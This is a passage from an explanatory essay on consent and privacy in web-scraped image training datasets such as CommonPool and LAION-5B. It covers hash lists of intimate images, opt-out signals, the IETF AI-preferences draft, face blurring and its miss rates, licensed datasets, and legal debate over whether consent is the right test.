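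Even a correct match shows only who is in the picture. The club member who told her employer she was ill might enrol because she likes her professional portraits, and the registry would then clear the dinner photograph as well. To prevent that, she would have to approve pictures one by one. The registry would also have to check people's identities, or a former partner could enrol a woman's face without telling her.

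### Lists of pictures that people object to

StopNCII, the database of hashes of intimate pictures, avoids face recognition by matching pictures instead of people. The British charity SWGfL launched it with Meta in 2021. An adult selects an intimate picture on her own phone or computer, which computes the hash, so the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to partner platforms, which compare it with what their users post. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for sexual pictures of people under 18. The service is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

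The lists are growing quickly. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* reports that the number of hashes had passed a million by the service's third anniversary, up 130 per cent in a year. About a year later the total was two million, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). O'Brien's *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery* notes that Google agreed to use the hashes in its search engine later than much of the industry.

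It is unclear whether any AI developer checks training data against either list. StopNCII's operators describe it as a way to stop pictures from spreading between platforms. The developers' promises and model cards discussed in the last section concern child abuse images or sexual content in general, not lists of adult NCII. But any developer or curator could check pictures against the lists while it still had them.

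A match normally means that the person shown objected to the picture, but StopNCII does not see the picture and cannot check this, so someone could list a politician's press photograph as a prank. That could suppress a legitimate post on a social network, whereas a developer filtering training data would lose only one picture. Developers could therefore use these lists more freely than platforms do, with a looser matching threshold and no human review.

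The lists cover only a small part of the problem. To use one, a person has to know that the picture exists and have a copy of it, and someone filmed by a hidden camera may not meet either condition. In the United States, 2 per cent of internet users told Data & Society that someone had posted a nude or nearly nude picture of them, which would amount to millions of people in one country. Some of the listed pictures have never been online, because people also submit pictures that they fear a former partner will post. A picture's absence from the lists is therefore no sign that the person in it consented.

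### Opt-outs and signals

An opt-out scheme allows a use until someone objects. The company Spawning builds tools that let people search datasets and register objections, and Hugging Face has connected these tools to the pages where it hosts datasets such as CommonPool. Hong and colleagues argue that, like LAION's old search tool, this helps only people who already suspect they are in the data. Lee and colleagues add that many people do not know that scraping and training happen, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want.

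Makers of new datasets still rely on this approach. *MONET* (2026) describes an open image-text dataset assembled from earlier ones, including part of LAION-5B. According to its datasheet, "Consent was not collected by us." People shown in the pictures can ask the maintainers to remove them from later versions. The datasheet also lists the earlier datasets as permissively licensed, but such a licence may cover only the table of links, as CommonPool's does.

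Website owners have more ways to object, and many of them do. Lee and colleagues examined the robots.txt files of the fifty largest sources in a part of CommonPool. Files covering about 578,000 samples mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and 93 per cent of those samples came from sites that barred it completely. Files covering about 224,000 samples mentioned Google's image-search crawler, and none barred it completely. These owners apparently want people to find their pictures but do not want companies to train on them.

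CommonPool's download tool ignores robots.txt, the file in which site owners name the crawlers they want to keep out. By default, it also does not identify itself as GPTBot or any other crawler that the owners named. The tool does skip images that have a refusal attached, which prevented about 51,000 downloads in Hong and colleagues' sample. To protect a whole site this way, an owner has to attach a refusal to every image.

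Some sites restricted access to their pictures only after developers could already have downloaded them. About 19 per cent of the failed downloads in that sample occurred because the downloader lacked permission to access the picture. One site that now requires a login accounts for roughly 50 million pictures in the full dataset. Developers who downloaded CommonPool before the site required a login may have all of them.

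Terms of service and copyright marks are further signals, but software has trouble reading them. About 60 per cent of the samples from the fifty largest sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Many of those sites only store files for others, so their terms may not reflect what the picture's owner wants. Watermarks appear on an estimated 9 to 13 per cent of CommonPool's pictures. LAION-5B came with an automatic score for detecting watermarks. When Lee and colleagues checked the score by hand at the usual threshold, it caught only 51 per cent of the watermarked pictures, and 34 per cent of the pictures it flagged had a watermark.

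The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is trying to replace this muddle with one vocabulary. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, search and the training of generative models. Someone can allow or disallow each use, and if they do neither, their preference for it is "unknown". If people state different preferences about the same file, the most restrictive one applies unless there is another way to resolve the conflict.

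That last rule could help the people depicted, because if the woman at the club dinner could attach a refusal to the photograph, it would override the club's permission. But she controls neither the file nor the server, and the draft warns that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. The draft also doesn't specify how to treat "unknown", which would be the answer for most pictures. A curator who treats it as permission is running an opt-out scheme, so asking for consent means treating it as refusal.

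The vocabulary is also far from settled. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* listed August 2026 as the target date for the standard, but that month's draft still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. An earlier final review had also failed to reach agreement, according to notes from an IETF meeting, so the chairs cut the disputed terms. Even a finished standard would only communicate someone's preferences to companies. Keller and Thomson state that it will not ensure that anyone follows them.

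Content credentials are signed records, attached to a picture file, of who made the picture and how they edited it. The maker can include a statement that nobody may use the picture for AI training. The signature makes it hard to alter the record without detection, but websites often strip the record when they resize a picture. The statement also comes from the photographer or publisher rather than the person depicted, so a former partner who photographed a woman could sign a valid credential that permits training without her consent.

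### Taking people out of the pictures

A curator who cannot get people's consent might instead try to make them unrecognisable. CommonPool's makers ran a free face detector on every picture and published the position of each face it found. The download tool blurs those areas unless the user switches blurring off. But anyone who wants a collection of faces can use the published positions to extract them from the pictures.

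*DataComp* reports a test of the detector on 3,293 pictures, which counted a success only when the detector found every clearly visible face. The detector's recall was 90.53 per cent, compared with 93.75 per cent for Amazon's commercial detector. If a fifth of CommonPool's pictures show faces, a miss rate of 9.47 per cent leaves about 240 million pictures with at least one face unblurred.

Hong and colleagues arrived at a firmer but lower figure. In their 100,000 random samples, Amazon's detector found faces in 1,445 pictures where the free detector had found none. They checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854, while the others were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, that is between 100 million and 119 million pictures with human faces that the free detector missed. The figure is a minimum because it excludes faces that both detectors missed and group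 photographs in which the software blurred some people but not others.

Most of the missed faces were small, and many would be hard to recognise, but some were large and clear. The missed faces were also darker than those the software caught and, as far as Amazon's age estimates can be trusted, younger. The researchers had separately found 139 pictures of faces with captions or text giving a full name together with a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The software would have left 20 of these pictures completely unblurred.

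Blurring faces reduces performance only slightly, at least for models that only interpret pictures. *DataComp* reports that CLIP models trained on blurred pictures scored 28.2 per cent on a standard recognition test, compared with 28.7 per cent without blurring. With a different selection of pictures, the scores were 19.6 per cent with blurring and 20.9 per cent without. Averages over a wider set of tests fell by 0.3 percentage points. The paper warns that blurring may do more harm to image generators, which have to draw faces.

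A small experiment supports the warning. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) describes training a generator on three datasets after blurring the faces. By the usual statistical measure, its pictures then resembled real ones less closely, with the largest decline for a dataset of everyday scenes. A second program's score for recognising the intended objects in the generated pictures fell by 5 points for that dataset, but by only 0.4 for street scenes. The generator was much smaller than commercial ones, but a model of any size that learns from blurred faces should learn to draw them.

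Blurring faces also leaves much information about people in the dataset. The caption may still name them, and friends can recognise them by their clothes or posture. CLIP models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could still predict people's race and gender better than chance, perhaps from unblurred faces, the rest of the picture, or both.

Deleting every picture with a detected face would protect more people. CommonPool would shrink by about a quarter, to 9.6 billion pictures, and roughly 1 per cent of those would still show a face that the detector had missed. In 2021, researchers at Oxford went further with PASS, a set of 1.4 million freely licensed pictures without people, checked by human reviewers. Models that learned general visual features from PASS did about as well on many later tasks as models that learned from ImageNet. This was true even for locating people's joints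 in photographs, after the models were trained for that task on some pictures of people.

PASS shows that a model can learn most of what it needs about shapes, textures and objects without pictures of people. This does not solve the problem for image generators, because users expect them to draw people, but it reduces the number of pictures for which a developer needs consent.

### Training only on licensed or commissioned pictures

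A developer can also start with pictures whose licensing terms it knows. In 2023, Gokaslan and colleagues described CommonCanvas, a family of image generators trained on about 70 million Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences. That is about 3 per cent of the number of pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 2. Few of the photographs had useful captions, so the researchers used another model to write them. In their tests, people rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

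That comparison was with an older model, but developers have since trained stronger models on licensed data. In 2025 the Israeli company Bria released FIBO, which it says it trained only on licensed pictures. Its researchers reported that FIBO followed detailed descriptions more closely than the other open models they tested. Adobe and Getty Images also sell generators trained on their own libraries. A developer can therefore make a useful image generator without scraping the web, although none of these examples shows that it would match the best model trained on scraped data.

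Neither a Creative Commons licence nor an older stock release establishes that the people in a picture agreed to its use in training AI. But models trained on such pictures show that a developer can manage with far fewer than a web-scale dataset contains, which makes it more realistic to ask the people in them.

Sony's consent-based dataset, FHIBE, cost about $74 per published picture, excluding the salaries of Sony's own staff. If a generator needed 70 million pictures and a fifth of them showed people, commissioning those 14 million at Sony's price would cost about $1 billion, including about $420 million in payments to participants. The price per picture would probably fall at that scale, since Sony's included fixed costs for lawyers and a data platform. Sony also found fraud, which would not necessarily fall with the price, and a developer buying 14 million pictures would attract more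 people trying to sell strangers' pictures.

Developers could also combine the two approaches, taking pictures without people from the web and commissioning the rest. They would still have to find out how many pictures of people a generator needs. If it needed one million, the cost at Sony's price would fall to $74 million.

### Is consent the right test?

Lee and colleagues want dataset makers to ask for consent first, and they cite research with artists and other rights holders who want the same. The best argument for this position is that it puts the work on the people who benefit. A consent rule requires the developer to find willing people, instead of leaving millions of strangers to search for themselves in datasets they have never heard of, as an opt-out does. If the developer can't find them, it caused that problem by choosing to collect pictures in a way that lost track of who was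 in them.

Both sides can cite medical research as a precedent. American ethics boards may waive consent for a study of existing records if the risk to patients is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. But an independent board must first review the particular study and its stated purpose, and a general image generator does not limit its users to any such purpose.

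Researchers who publish open datasets fear that a strict consent rule would leave the field to a few large firms. The sums above support this fear. Adobe and Getty Images already own libraries and have contracts with photographers, and a company with billions to spend could commission the images it lacked, but a university group could not. Without open datasets, the public could lose its best way to find out what models learn from. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose less for fear of legal trouble.

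This is a serious objection to making consent the only lawful route, but it does not show that the people in open datasets have agreed to be there. The objection is also partly about cost, and governments or foundations could pay for a shared collection of pictures whose subjects have consented. Researchers created both CommonCanvas and PASS using freely licensed photographs, so open work does not always depend on indiscriminate scraping.

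In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that people cannot manage their privacy by consenting to each use of their data separately. Too many organisations ask for consent, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when people gave them away. But he saw a dilemma, because forbidding people to consent would take away choices that some of them want to make.

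*Murky Consent* (2024) proposes treating most privacy consent as doubtful. Such consent would give a company only weak permission, along with duties that no signature could remove, such as not exposing people to unreasonable risk. If this approach were applied to training data, a developer would have to check for abuse images and stop its model from reproducing faces, whether or not everyone depicted had signed a form.

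Solove and the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog have argued that scraping conflicts with nearly every established principle of fair data use, because scrapers give no notice, state no purpose and keep far more data than they need. Solove thinks that making consent less central to privacy law would increase developers' responsibilities.

Hong and colleagues accept this criticism of individual consent, but it also applies to their own proposal. They would change American state laws so that scraped personal data no longer counts as "publicly available" unless the company can show that the person had "actual knowledge and intent to permit unrestricted downstream use". For a photograph, evidence of that would be hard to distinguish from a consent form. Almost no picture in CommonPool would meet this standard, even those that people had posted of themselves. Hong and colleagues also suggest requiring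 companies to record where each item came from, why they considered it public and whether the site's terms allowed scraping. This would be easier to meet, because a company could do much of it automatically if it kept the page address.

Solove's case is strongest for ordinary pictures. If each of the six diners were asked for consent, most would answer hurriedly and few could assess the question. His case is weaker for sexual pictures of adults, because consent is often the only thing that separates a performer's work from a crime against her. There are also far fewer sexual pictures, and removing most of the explicit ones shrank LAION's dataset by only 3 per cent. Requiring documented consent from everyone shown in a sexual picture before developers could train on it would therefore remove little of a general image generator's training data, even if every developer responded by discarding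 all such pictures.
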